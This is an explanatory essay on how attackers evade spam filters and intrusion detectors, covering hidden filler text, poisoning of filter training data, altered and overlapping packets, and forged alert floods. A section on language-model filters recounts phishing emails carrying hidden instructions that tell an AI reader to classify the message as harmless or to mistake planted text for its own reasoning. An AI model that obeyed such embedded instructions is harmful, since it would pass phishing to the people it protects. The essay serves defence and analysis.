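Legitimate emails also contain hidden content. Marketing emails often include invisible images that record whether someone has opened the email. Many emails also contain separate layouts for phones and large screens, and the recipient's program displays only the one that fits. Talos searched mail from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for nine simple hiding methods and found them much more common in spam than in legitimate mail, even though the count included invisible tracking images. Talos concluded that irrelevant hidden text, as opposed to hidden images or layouts, occurs mostly and perhaps only in spam. However, the sample consisted of messages that Cisco's customers had reclassified, so it may not represent email in general.

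In July 2026 the security company Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails with hidden text since April. The emails offered expiring reward points and gift cards, and the hidden text contained random stories, everyday conversation and project notes. Words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book" were meant to offset "rewards", "expires" and "card". The senders used several hiding methods at once so that the text would stay invisible if one failed. Barracuda notes that AI can write a different story for every email at almost no cost, which makes signatures of known filler useless.

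Cisco and Barracuda both sell email security and benefit when customers worry about such attacks. Barracuda's million includes only the emails it detected, so we don't know how many others got through. The loan campaign with invisible characters inside words was larger, although the two counts come from different companies with different customers. Talos itself describes the effect of hidden text on email defences as underexplored.

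### Filters that use language models

Some newer filters use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to assess each email. The model doesn't add up fixed scores for words, but text the recipient never sees can still mislead it. If the filter gives it the email's code, the model receives the hidden story along with the visible message, and Barracuda warns that it may not distinguish the two unless its developers have trained or instructed it to ignore hidden content.

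Talos demonstrated the problem with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Given the full code of a phishing email about an expiring password, the model rated the sender's intent as neutral. Adding a short piece of hidden text changed the rating to positive. Another addition changed the model's description of the email from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. Talos used only one email and no other defences, and presented the result as a warning against using language models carelessly.

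Added harmless text only dilutes the evidence that an email is malicious, while a prompt injection gives the model instructions, for example to classify the email as safe. Counts need to separate the two because some security companies call both "prompt injection". Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, used the term in May 2026 for two scams with hidden filler. A fake cloud-storage notice contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance announcement contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's system caught both. Bertiger and Wescott said that text containing instructions made up less than 1% of what they saw.

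Wescott told IT Brew that he had found "a few dozen" distinct cases of the filler tactic in one week. He said of the tactic, "We did not see it work," though he could imagine circumstances in which it would fool a filter.

A few real phishing emails have contained instructions for language models. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one sent on 6 September 2025 and found by the security company StrongestLayer. The email posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden text instructing any language model that read it to classify the message as harmless. The text also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse language detection. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, so even if the email had evaded a filter, the exploit would have worked only on computers without the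 update. StrongestLayer's account does not show that the instruction fooled any filter.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), published by Sublime in June 2026, gives a second example. It describes phishing emails that pretended to share a document and led to a page for stealing passwords. The emails also contained a passage, far below the visible message, that imitated web browser data and was written as though the AI system were describing its own task. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted the model to mistake the passage for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's system flagged the emails anyway, partly because the link redirected from a Google address to a malicious site and the sender had never written to the company before.

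In October 2026 Barracuda reported phishing emails with hidden instructions for the AI assistants that help people read their mail. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, says these emails were meant to manipulate both the assistant and the person using it. An attack on an assistant can succeed even if the spam filter works normally, as long as the email reaches the inbox.

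None of these reports documents a hidden instruction that got a malicious email past a filter. This is only weak evidence that the method fails, because a filter that followed one would have recorded the email as safe. The reports do show that attackers have tried this method and that the security companies saw it much less often than plain filler.

### Judging only what the recipient sees

If the two good words in the example message are invisible and the filter removes them before calculating the score, the odds go back to 300. Talos recommends that all filters remove invisible text, and Microsoft recommends the same for AI assistants that read email. This works against both filler and instructions, because the hidden text is gone before a filter scores the message or a language model reads it.

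It is hard for a filter to determine what a recipient will see. Text in almost the same colour as its background is still displayed, so the filter needs a rule for how faint text must be before it counts as hidden. An email with separate layouts for phones and computers looks different depending on the device. The instructions that Scholten and Filar found were visible, but in small grey print below a long blank space, where few people would scroll. A filter working from a picture of the whole email would still have read them.

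Throwing away hidden text also throws away evidence. A romance scene inside an insurance notice is a good reason for suspicion, and Sublime's AI system cited the irrelevant story when it flagged that email. Barracuda therefore advises comparing the visible message with the underlying code. A filter can't block every email that contains hidden content, because hidden content also has innocent uses.

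Spammers can also put their filler in plain view. Lowd and Meek pointed out that an attacker could find ordinary paragraphs on the web that were rich in good words, and the emails in Scholten and Filar's report included a real but unrelated email conversation. One defense is to judge the parts of a message separately, so that an innocent paragraph can't offset a sales pitch. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes a filter by Jorgensen and colleagues that does this by dividing each email into segments. Its designers reported that it resisted good words better than the usual methods.

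But some spam has no suspicious words to dilute. In 2003 Graham was already receiving what he called "spam of the future", a friendly line of plain text followed by a link to a website that contained the sales pitch. Such messages made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed. He suggested that filters follow the link and analyze the linked page, or check whether other users had reported the site.

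## Have spammers corrupted what filters learn?

Retraining is the best defence against new misspellings and good words, but a filter that learns from its users' reports can also learn from false ones sent by attackers. This is called poisoning, and it changes how the filter judges all later mail, whereas adding good words to a message disguises only that message.

Large mail services rely heavily on users' spam reports. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to rate senders' reputations and learn new rules. Mail from senders with very low reputations went straight to the spam folder. But many users rarely reported anything, and many rarely checked the spam folder for legitimate mail. Honest "Not Spam" clicks are therefore scarce, which gives false ones more influence.

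### Two ways to teach a filter wrongly

Suppose a filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. "Viagra" appeared in 2,000 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, and "order" appeared in 3,000 and 1,000. Their likelihood ratios are therefore 100 and 3, and multiplying them gives odds of 300 to 1 that the example message is spam.

A spammer now opens some accounts with the mail service, sends the advertisement to them and marks 500 copies as legitimate. When the filter is retrained, "viagra" appears in 520 of the 10,500 messages marked legitimate, which lowers the word's ratio to about 4. The ratio for "order" falls to 2.1. The message's odds of being spam are now about 8.5, just under the threshold of 9, so the filter delivers the advertisement to everyone with its wording unchanged. The spammer's copies make up 2.4% of the training messages.

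An attacker can also teach a filter that legitimate mail is spam, by sending spam full of ordinary words and waiting for recipients to report it. If an uncommon word has appeared in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message, its ratio of spam to legitimate messages is 1/20, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. After recipients report 200 more spam messages containing the word, the ratio is about 10, and the word is evidence of spam. Most words are uncommon, so a few hundred long messages can do this to thousands of words.

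Making legitimate mail look like spam requires less access than making spam look legitimate. The attacker only has to send email, because honest users will report it, and doesn't need accounts whose reports the filter will learn from. Even a separate filter for each user, as Graham wanted, would not stop someone from sending poisoned spam to a chosen victim.

### The SpamBayes experiments

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the second method on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation trained one filter on all its users' mail and retrained it regularly, perhaps every week. They also assumed that the attacker could write anything in the body of an email but could not choose its headers, and that the filter always learned the attack emails as spam.

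In a "dictionary attack", each email contained tens of thousands of words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups. The Usenet version did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real email. When 101 of these emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that point, most users would be better off turning off the filter, and they would then see all the spam.

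The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. The attack emails were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A mail service could easily notice messages of that length. Nelson and colleagues expected an attack with fewer words to be harder to detect, but did not test ways of hiding one.

They also tried to suppress one particular message. For example, a contractor who wanted to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentioned the rival's name, products and employees. Once the filter had learned from that spam, it might put the real bid in the junk folder.

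To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages, half of them spam. They then added 300 attack emails. When the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to guess every word because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

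*Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, by Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, applied the idea to elections. Helios, an online voting system, emails voters the passwords they need to vote. If a filter hides that email, the voter can't vote, and Helios does nothing about the missing vote. The researchers trained Bogofilter, another free filter, on 50 spam emails they had written using words from Helios's standard emails. Each was 115 words long, about the length of a genuine Helios message. In some cases, fewer than 50 were enough to push a genuine election email above Bogofilter's spam threshold of 99%.

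These emails were far shorter than the ones in the dictionary attack, so length alone would not reveal them. But the researchers assumed that the victim would report every attack email and would not look for a missing password. They did not try the attack on Gmail for fear of keeping real voters from getting their passwords, since Gmail users share a filter and real organisations hold elections with Helios.

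### Two defences and their costs

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first checks each message before the filter learns from it. The filter trains on a small sample of mail twice, once with the new message and once without it, and counts how many of 50 other messages it gets wrong each time. It does this with five different samples and rejects the new message if adding it causes too many extra errors.

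In a small trial, this defence caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding one attack email to the training data made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam email led to at most 4.4 more, so a limit between those figures separated the two. The defence requires extra computation because the filter has to run several small training sessions for every message it might learn from. It also failed against attacks designed to make the filter misclassify one particular email. That email hasn't arrived yet when the filter is trained, so tests on old mail may not reveal the damage.

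The second defence moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the spam scores of nearly all mail, including real spam, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The filter trains on half its messages, scores the other half, and sets its thresholds where they best separate spam from legitimate mail. Under attack, this filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, though it rated a moderate amount "unsure". But it also rated almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails were only 1% of the training set, so users would have had to sort most of that spam themselves.

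### False votes at Hotmail

The best-documented attacks on real mail services used the other method, making spam look legitimate. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several associates over a spam attack on Hotmail. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) called it one of the largest ever on the service. Mizhen had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail users, according to *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (Virus Bulletin, 2010).

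Microsoft alleged that the defendants created millions of Hotmail accounts, sent their own spam to them and hired workers to mark the messages as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports from the complaint that the accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. The defendants also joined two Microsoft programmes for bulk email senders, which gave them detailed data on their mail's performance.

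The false votes allegedly misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software. An associate of Mizhen's told Microsoft that the messages couldn't be spam, because statistics showed users moving them out of the junk folder. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages. The complaint says the scheme got a vast quantity of spam to real users, but it is hard to tell how much got through because of what the filter had learned and how much because Microsoft unblocked it. These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment.

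Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reports that one defendant allegedly supplied verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand, or $15,000 for a million. But Microsoft (2010) said in a blog post that the scheme took a lot of manual work and that few spammers would go to that much trouble.

### False votes by hijacked accounts

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) described an automated version in *Spam or ham?*. In four months of votes at a large webmail provider, they found that spammers were using bots, or automated programs, to control other people's email accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over for this purpose, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

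Hijacked accounts are useful to a spammer because they have real owners and may have years of ordinary activity. The false votes let the computers that sent the spam keep sending for longer before the provider blocked them. This is evidence of a real-world effect, though the study's abstract does not quantify the extra spam delivered.

### The attempts on Gmail

In Google's clearest account, *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google had seen at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

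This is good evidence that spammers still considered the method worth trying against one of the world's largest mail services, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Bursztein does not report whether more spam reached inboxes during or after the attempts, or how many accounts took part. He also does not explain how Google worked out that spam groups were responsible, or how it separated one attempt from the next. The count would also omit any attempt Google failed to notice.

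Bursztein also warns that people use false complaints to get legitimate content penalised. His examples are a flood of one-star ratings for CNN's app and a black-market post about using Google against a competitor. Neither involves a spam filter, so neither shows anyone using the Berkeley group's attacks on real email.

More recent evidence comes from companies that openly sell a similar service, called "warm-up", to businesses that send unsolicited sales emails. A network of accounts exchanges messages with the customer's account to improve its reputation. Mailwarm's *Email warmup tool to avoid the spam folder* advertises more than 5,000 accounts that take a customer's messages out of the spam folder, open them, mark them as important and reply.

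GMass, an email marketing company, ran a free warm-up network with more than 80,000 accounts at any one time. It closed the network on 31 January 2023 after Google threatened to cut off the company's access to the Gmail interface its software used. GMass acknowledged that warm-up systems exist to fool Google's systems, and said warm-up had made a difference to delivery, but gave no measurements. In November 2025, Google's own software marketplace still listed WarmInbox, a warm-up service that simulates opens, clicks and replies.

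Warm-up differs from the attacks on Hotmail and Gmail because its customers are mostly trying to build a good reputation for a new account before they send sales emails, some of which may be legal. But the false signals are much the same, and a filter that learns from them will trust the sender more than real recipients would.

### Protecting the training data

Bursztein recommends three defences against false votes. One is to limit how much any user or internet address can contribute to the training data. A service can cap the number of reports it uses from each account, or give less weight to each further report from the same account. In the worked example, a single account could have supplied all 500 false reports, but if the filter used only one report per account, the spammer would need 500 accounts.

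A cap on votes per account does little unless accounts are hard to get, and at the prices in Microsoft's complaint, 500 accounts would cost $7.50. The alleged Hotmail scheme would have stayed under almost any cap, because 200,000 votes a day spread evenly over a million accounts is one vote per account every five days. Fake accounts were not rare at Hotmail. *BotGraph*, a system for finding accounts that networks of hijacked computers had created, identified over 26 million of them in two months of Hotmail logs.

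BotGraph looked for groups of accounts whose activity was connected, because an account that looks normal by itself may look suspicious alongside thousands of others doing the same thing. Ramachandran and colleagues also grouped accounts to find the false voters. A service that can identify such a group can discard all its votes or count them as one.

Another defence is to compare each newly trained filter with the previous one before using it. An email service can run both on the same incoming mail while acting only on the old filter's decisions. Poisoning helps a spammer only if it changes the filter's decisions. If the new filter accepts thousands of similar messages that the old one blocked, engineers can investigate before any of them reach an inbox. But spam keeps changing, so a good new filter should also disagree with the old one, and someone has to work out which differences are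 improvements. A patient attacker could also poison the filter through small changes at each retraining.

The third defence is a trusted test set, a collection of spam and legitimate mail that experts have checked. The service uses a new filter only if it classifies these messages correctly. Attackers can't vote on them, so false reports can't corrupt the test. If the set contained the example advertisement, the poisoned filter would fail the test because it would give the advertisement a probability of 0.89 and not block it. The service has to keep the set up to date, and the set protects only the kinds of mail it contains. It would probably catch a dictionary attack, which damages legitimate mail of every kind, but could easily miss an attack on one company's bid.

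## How do altered packets slip past an intrusion detector?

Hidden text works on a spam filter because the filter and the recipient's screen interpret the same email differently. An intrusion detection system has the same weakness. It receives a copy of the traffic going to the computers it protects and has to predict how each of them will interpret it.

### Packets and reassembly

A computer sending a file splits it into numbered packets, because packets can arrive out of order. The receiving computer sorts them, discards any that are damaged and joins the rest, a process called reassembly. The sender resends any packet the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Equipment along the way can also split a large packet into fragments, which the receiver has to join back into a packet first.

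Suppose the signature of an attack is the word "attack". If the attacker spreads the letters over several packets, no single packet contains the word, so the detector has to reassemble the stream before searching it. But the detector only observes the traffic, so it can't request another copy of a packet it missed, and it gets no notice when the target discards a packet.

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described two ways to exploit this. In insertion, the detector accepts a packet that the target drops. The attacker sends the letters of "attack" in separate packets, along with an extra X that the target will discard. The target reassembles ATTACK, but the detector reassembles ATXTACK, which doesn't match the signature. In evasion, the target accepts a packet that the detector drops. If the detector drops the packet with the second A, it is left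 with ATTCK while the target still gets ATTACK. (This is a narrower meaning of "evasion" than the usual one, since both methods get malicious traffic past the detector.)

Insertion works when the detector is less strict than the target computer about which packets it accepts, and evasion works when it is stricter. Making a detector stricter therefore prevents some insertion but allows more evasion. The detector needs to be exactly as strict as the computer it protects, which is difficult on a large network with many kinds of computer.

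Sometimes the detector and the target computer handle a packet differently because of a mistake in the detector. Every packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, and most computers discard a packet whose checksum is wrong. A detector that doesn't verify checksums will accept packets that the target drops, and its makers can fix that by adding the check.

Even carefully written detection software can analyze packets that the target never receives. Each packet carries a counter that every router on its path reduces by one, and a router drops the packet when the counter runs out. A packet can therefore expire after passing the detector, and the detector needs a map of the network to predict when this will happen.

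Two packets can also overlap, supplying different data for the same position in the stream. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and several other systems sometimes replaced it with the newer data. An attacker who knows which system the target runs can send a stream that is harmless under the detector's rule but an attack under the target's.

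### The products tested in 1998

Ptacek and Newsham tried these methods on four products. They imitated a well-known attack on web servers, which all four could detect when it arrived normally, and sent it to a target computer in about two dozen unusual ways. The target's own output showed whether the attack had really arrived. These are four of the results:

| What the researchers sent | Correct response | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
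|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack, cut into fragments | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The attack, with one packet out of order | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The attack, inside the packet that opens the connection | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Packets with a wrong checksum, which the target drops | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

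None of the four products passed any of the fragment tests that Ptacek and Newsham ran on it, so an attacker could have hidden from all of them by fragmenting every packet. NFR could reassemble fragments, but did not then search the result for signatures. The failures with out-of-order packets are almost as surprising, because packets often arrive out of order in normal traffic. The researchers suspected that nobody had tested the products in depth.

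According to the paper's abstract, every system was vulnerable to each kind of attack. SessionWall-3 passed all three tests labelled "insert", but it lost track of a connection when the researchers added forged opening packets that the target ignored, which is also insertion. The evidence on NetRanger is thinner than the rest. The system came only with its own expensive hardware, so the researchers had to borrow access from an organisation that owned one, and they skipped many of the tests. NFR was a general tool for monitoring networks, not a finished intrusion detector.

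### Rewriting the traffic

A detector that tries to follow every possible interpretation of a stream soon has too many to track, as Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) showed in *Network Intrusion Detection*. In their example, an attacker sends two different letters for each of four positions, so the stream could spell "root", "nice" or any of 14 other combinations. Each further position doubles the number, so 20 positions give more than a million.

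Handley and colleagues proposed a normaliser, a device that rewrites ambiguous packets before they reach the detector and the target. For example, when two packets contain different data for the same position, the normaliser can replace the later data with the earlier, so that the detector and the target receive the same data. It doesn't have to work out which version the target would have kept. Handley and colleagues went through the protocols field by field and found more than 70 corrections of this kind. Another group developed the same basic idea at about the same time and called its device a protocol scrubber.

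Some of these corrections damage legitimate traffic. A normaliser can raise the counter on every packet so that none expires between the detector and the target, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that relies on packets expiring. The normaliser also has to store information about unfinished connections, and an attacker can try to fill its memory. A detector that fails this way leaves the network running unmonitored. An overloaded normaliser can block traffic instead, which is safer but gives the attacker a way to cut off legitimate users. Restarting a normaliser also causes problems, because it loses its record of how the connections already in progress began.

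Speed was less of an obstacle. The researchers' program handled 100,000 packets a second, and they estimated that ordinary PC hardware could keep up with a 100-megabit-per-second link in both directions.

### Matching the detector to each computer

A detector can also leave the traffic unchanged and interpret it as the computer it protects would. Handley and colleagues thought this could be an immense task, since the detector would need a model of every variant of every system on the site. Snort, a widely used free intrusion detector, adopted a limited version of this approach. An administrator records which operating system runs at each address, and Snort resolves overlapping packets as that system would. Suricata, another free detector, works similarly.

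These rules come from tests that Judy Novak and Steve Sturges published in 2005 and 2007, and operating systems have changed since. The newest version of Windows named in Snort's *README.stream5* is Vista.

### The "advanced evasion" dispute

In October 2010 the Finnish security company Stonesoft announced that it had discovered a new category of threat. According to its *Advanced Evasion Techniques Bypass Almost All Current Network Security Systems* (2010), the techniques could get known viruses and worms past current security devices "without leaving a trace". They combined several tricks at different layers of the network's protocols. Stonesoft found them with a test program that used its own networking software instead of the operating system's, so it could send sequences of packets that an ordinary computer would not. One technique made a new connection resemble an old one that the detector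 had already inspected.

ICSA Labs, a company that tests security products, confirmed that the evasion techniques worked. Threatpost's *Warning About IDS Evasion Greeted by Chorus of ‘Meh’* counts about 40 of them, while Route Fifty's *Security vendors slow to respond to new evasion techniques* (2011) counts 23 in the first batch. Schwartz (2010) reported in *Stonesoft Warns Of Complex Hacking Technique Vulnerability* that Finland's computer emergency team, CERT-FI, classed them as vulnerabilities because they defeated existing protection.

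Much of the industry was unimpressed. Chris Wysopal of the software-testing company Veracode compared Stonesoft to someone who finds a few new examples of a famous type of bug and claims to have discovered the type. Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, said Snort handled every technique Stonesoft had reported. It also pointed out that Stonesoft was advertising its own product as the best defence, although that product had failed an independent evasion test in 2009. Sourcefire competed with Stonesoft, so it also had a commercial interest in the dispute.

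Bob Walder was better placed to judge because he had founded NSS Labs, which ran the 2009 test. In *Discovery of Advanced Evasion Techniques (AET) Could Cause Headaches For IPS/NGFW Vendors*, Walder (2010) accepted that the techniques existed but called them an extension of a known threat. Later that month, he also criticised the vendors, recalling that he had failed the same products year after year for the same problem.

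The vendors' responses support both of his points. Sandeep (2010), a product manager at Palo Alto Networks, promised signatures for most of the evasions the next day, which suggests that the company's product had been missing at least some of them. Help Net Security's *124 new advanced evasion techniques discovered* reports that in February 2011 Stonesoft announced 124 more techniques and disputed other companies' claims to have fixed the first batch. That summer, Mark Boltz of Stonesoft conceded that evasion had long been known and asked why nobody was fixing it.

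The dispute produced very little evidence about whether criminals used the techniques. Threatpost found no sign of anyone using them in real attacks. Matt McKinley, a Stonesoft manager, believed attackers were already using them and that this would account for many unexplained break-ins. But break-ins can go unexplained for other reasons, such as missing logs or stolen passwords, so the unexplained cases don't favour his explanation over any other. Jack Walsh of ICSA Labs said vendors had limited time and concentrated on the attacks they thought likely.

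### Letting software find the gaps

Until then, researchers had mostly looked for these disagreements by hand. In *Automatic Discovery of Evasion Vulnerabilities*, Levomäki, Niemi and Jalio automated the search by generating unusual traffic and checking whether security devices reassembled it correctly.

In 2020 Wang, Zhu and colleagues presented *SYMTCP*, a program that analyses the target's networking code to find packets that would reach the points where the target accepts or drops them. It then sends those packets past a detector to check whether the detector handles them the same way. It could produce tens of thousands of candidate packets in less than an hour. In tests on Snort, on another free detector called Zeek and on China's national censorship system, the Great Firewall, *SYMTCP* rediscovered known tricks and found new ones.

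Detectors can also fail before they search for any signature. Many first identify whether a connection uses a web, email or other protocol, then choose a program to decode it. *Attacks on Dynamic Protocol Detection of Open Source Network Security Monitoring Tools* (2019) shows that traffic designed to cause errors in this step worked against Suricata and two other monitoring systems.

*Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) returned to the overlapping packets of 1998. Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways, and the French group tested all nine on current operating systems and on Snort, Suricata and Zeek. Windows and Linux had changed how they reassembled fragments since Novak and Sturges's tests. All three detectors reassembled overlapping data differently from at least some of the systems they might have to protect, even when the administrator had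 chosen the most suitable setting.

The group then tested three overlapping pieces in *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025). Snort and Suricata handle three pieces by applying their rules for two. The researchers could predict an implementation's treatment of three pieces from its treatment of two in only 25 of 61 cases. They also found eight bugs in five programs, including Snort and Suricata. Suricata's developers have since patched one that affected fragments.

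These are all tests by researchers. They show that the weakness from 1998 still existed in 2025 in detectors that people use, but they don't show that any intruder had exploited it.

### Traffic that looks ordinary

An attacker can also make the traffic itself look normal, without interfering with reassembly. This matters most against anomaly detectors, which learn what a network's usual traffic looks like and flag anything different. One of them, PAYL, counted how often each byte value appeared in normal traffic and compared new packets with those frequencies.

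Attackers already had polymorphic code, which changes its encoding with every copy so that no fixed signature matches. The copies still don't look like normal traffic, so an anomaly detector can catch them. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues got past such detectors by re-encoding an attack so that its byte frequencies fitted the normal profile. They replaced some bytes with others and added padding to correct the proportions. If the letter "e" makes up 10% of a site's normal traffic, for example, it should make up about 10% of the disguised attack.

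The padding does the same job as good words in spam, but it is harder to get right. The attacker has to find out what is normal on that particular network and match a whole set of byte frequencies, while a spammer only has to push a score below a threshold. Fogla and colleagues showed in the laboratory that this could work against PAYL, which judged packets by these frequencies without interpreting the bytes.

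Documented intrusions have used a simpler kind of imitation. In December 2020 the security company FireEye reported that intruders had planted a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks. It then exchanged messages with its controllers over the web, in the format the genuine program used to report usage data to SolarWinds. Administrators expected an Orion server to send such messages. Thousands of organisations installed the update, and FireEye discovered the operation only while investigating a break-in at its own network.

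FireEye had described a related method in 2015, used by a program called Hammertoss that belonged to a group FireEye linked to Russia. Hammertoss looked for its instructions on Twitter and downloaded pictures containing hidden commands from the software-sharing site GitHub. It could restrict its activity to the victim's working hours. Because it connected to the real Twitter and GitHub, a detector that checked only the destination would not have flagged the traffic.

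Both groups sent their messages as a kind of traffic that the network already allowed, so neither had to match byte frequencies. It is hard to tell how much this imitation helped in the SolarWinds case, because the back door also arrived in a signed update from a trusted supplier.

### Why do incident reports seldom mention altered packets?

Public reports of intrusions seldom describe packets altered to confuse reassembly. They more often describe control traffic that imitates web services or uses encryption. Ptacek and Newsham assumed in 1998 that skilled attackers might already be using their methods, and Handley and colleagues noted in 2001 that hackers had discussed them. Stonesoft said in 2011 that it was studying techniques found in the wild as well as in its laboratory. These statements are much weaker evidence than an investigated case with a known victim.

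The lack of reported attacks could be partly because they are hard to detect. When the method works, the detector raises no alarm. The target's logs may record the reassembled request, but they don't normally record how the attacker divided it into packets. An investigator would need a recording of the raw traffic and would have to think to look for the trick. Snort can warn about abnormal packets, but its documentation lists that option as off by default. Such warnings also produce false alarms, since harmless but faulty equipment sends overlapping and inconsistent packets too.

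Attackers also have good reasons to avoid the method. Aubard and colleagues explain that attackers have to find out which operating system the target runs and how the detector treats it. A wrong guess may break the attack. It may also draw attention to the attack, because a connection made entirely of overlapping packets is almost certainly hostile.

The method works outside the laboratory. Censorship systems inspect traffic in much the same way as intrusion detectors, and researchers have repeatedly used altered packets to get past them. Failure on real networks therefore can't explain why intruders seem uninterested in the method.

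Encryption is probably a large part of the explanation. A signature can't match text that the detector can't read, and an attacker can use an encrypted connection without knowing the target's reassembly rules. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (2025) leaves encrypted tunnels out of its survey of evasion attacks because they bypass the detector's analysis rather than exploit a mistake in it. Once an intruder controls a computer inside the network, they control both ends of the connection, and Handley and colleagues conceded that neither a detector nor a normaliser could do much about encrypted messages between the two. Many websites also encrypt ordinary visits, so the detector may be unable to read even the initial attack on a web server.

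For these reasons, it seems more likely that attackers rarely use altered packets than that they use them widely without anyone noticing, although the reports can't settle the question. Altered packets remain useful where traffic is still readable, such as on internal networks without encryption or at companies that decrypt traffic to inspect it. They may also help an attacker who uses encryption. Aubard and colleagues point out that overlapping data at the start of an encrypted connection could corrupt the detector's record of the certificate, which identifies the server.

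## How do forged packets cause false alarms?

Intruders alter packets to avoid setting off the detector, but an attacker can also set it off so often that nobody can find the real alert.

False alarms are easy to cause because any packet that contains a signature will match it, even if the packet can't harm the computer that receives it. (Antivirus scanners have the same weakness with files.)

The sender can also lie about where a packet came from. The sender fills in both the source and destination addresses on every packet, and the network needs only the destination to deliver it, just as a letter arrives whatever return address is on the envelope. An internet provider can check that each customer's outgoing packets have that customer's address as their source, but some providers don't.

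The forger's main problem is that any reply goes to the false address. Most internet services use TCP, in which two computers exchange three short messages before sending data. The first computer asks to connect, the second agrees, and the first confirms. Forgers never see the second message, so they normally can't complete the connection.

*An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) called this kind of forgery "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. An attacker could use it to hide a real attack, blame someone else for one, or make a detector's logs worthless as evidence. The attacker could also trigger the same alarm repeatedly until staff learned to ignore it, then launch the real attack.

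### Burying the real alerts

Suppose a company's detector produces 100 genuine alerts a day and its analysts have time to read 500. An attacker adds 9,900 forged ones. If the analysts read 500 of the 10,000 at random, they will see an average of 500 × 100/10,000 = 5 genuine alerts. If a break-in caused one alert, there is a 95% chance that nobody reads it. With three alerts, the chance that nobody reads any is still about 86%.

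Analysts sort alerts by severity and group similar ones rather than choosing at random, so they could dismiss 9,900 copies of the same alert in seconds. For a flood to be useful, the attacker therefore has to imitate many attacks from many addresses. The analysts can also tell from the flood that somebody is attacking them, although they can't tell where to look.

### Why accurate detectors raise so many false alarms

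Many alerts are false even when nobody forges any. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this with the same rule that a naive Bayes spam filter uses:

$$\frac{P(\text{intrusion}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{P(\text{intrusion})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{intrusion})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

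Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers recorded 100,000 events a day. He assumed that two of these were intrusions, so the prior odds were about 2 to 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, it raises two real alarms and about 100 false ones on a typical day. An intrusion is 1,000 times as likely as a harmless event to set off an alarm, so the odds that an alarm is real are 0.02, or a probability of about 2%.

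If the false-alarm rate falls to 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. At that rate, 58% of alarms are real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate because nearly all events are harmless.

The figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, and Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied on studies of people who monitor power stations and other industrial plants. These studies suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Forged alerts add to the detector's ordinary false alarms, and staff who already distrust it are easier to fool.

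### Stick and Snot

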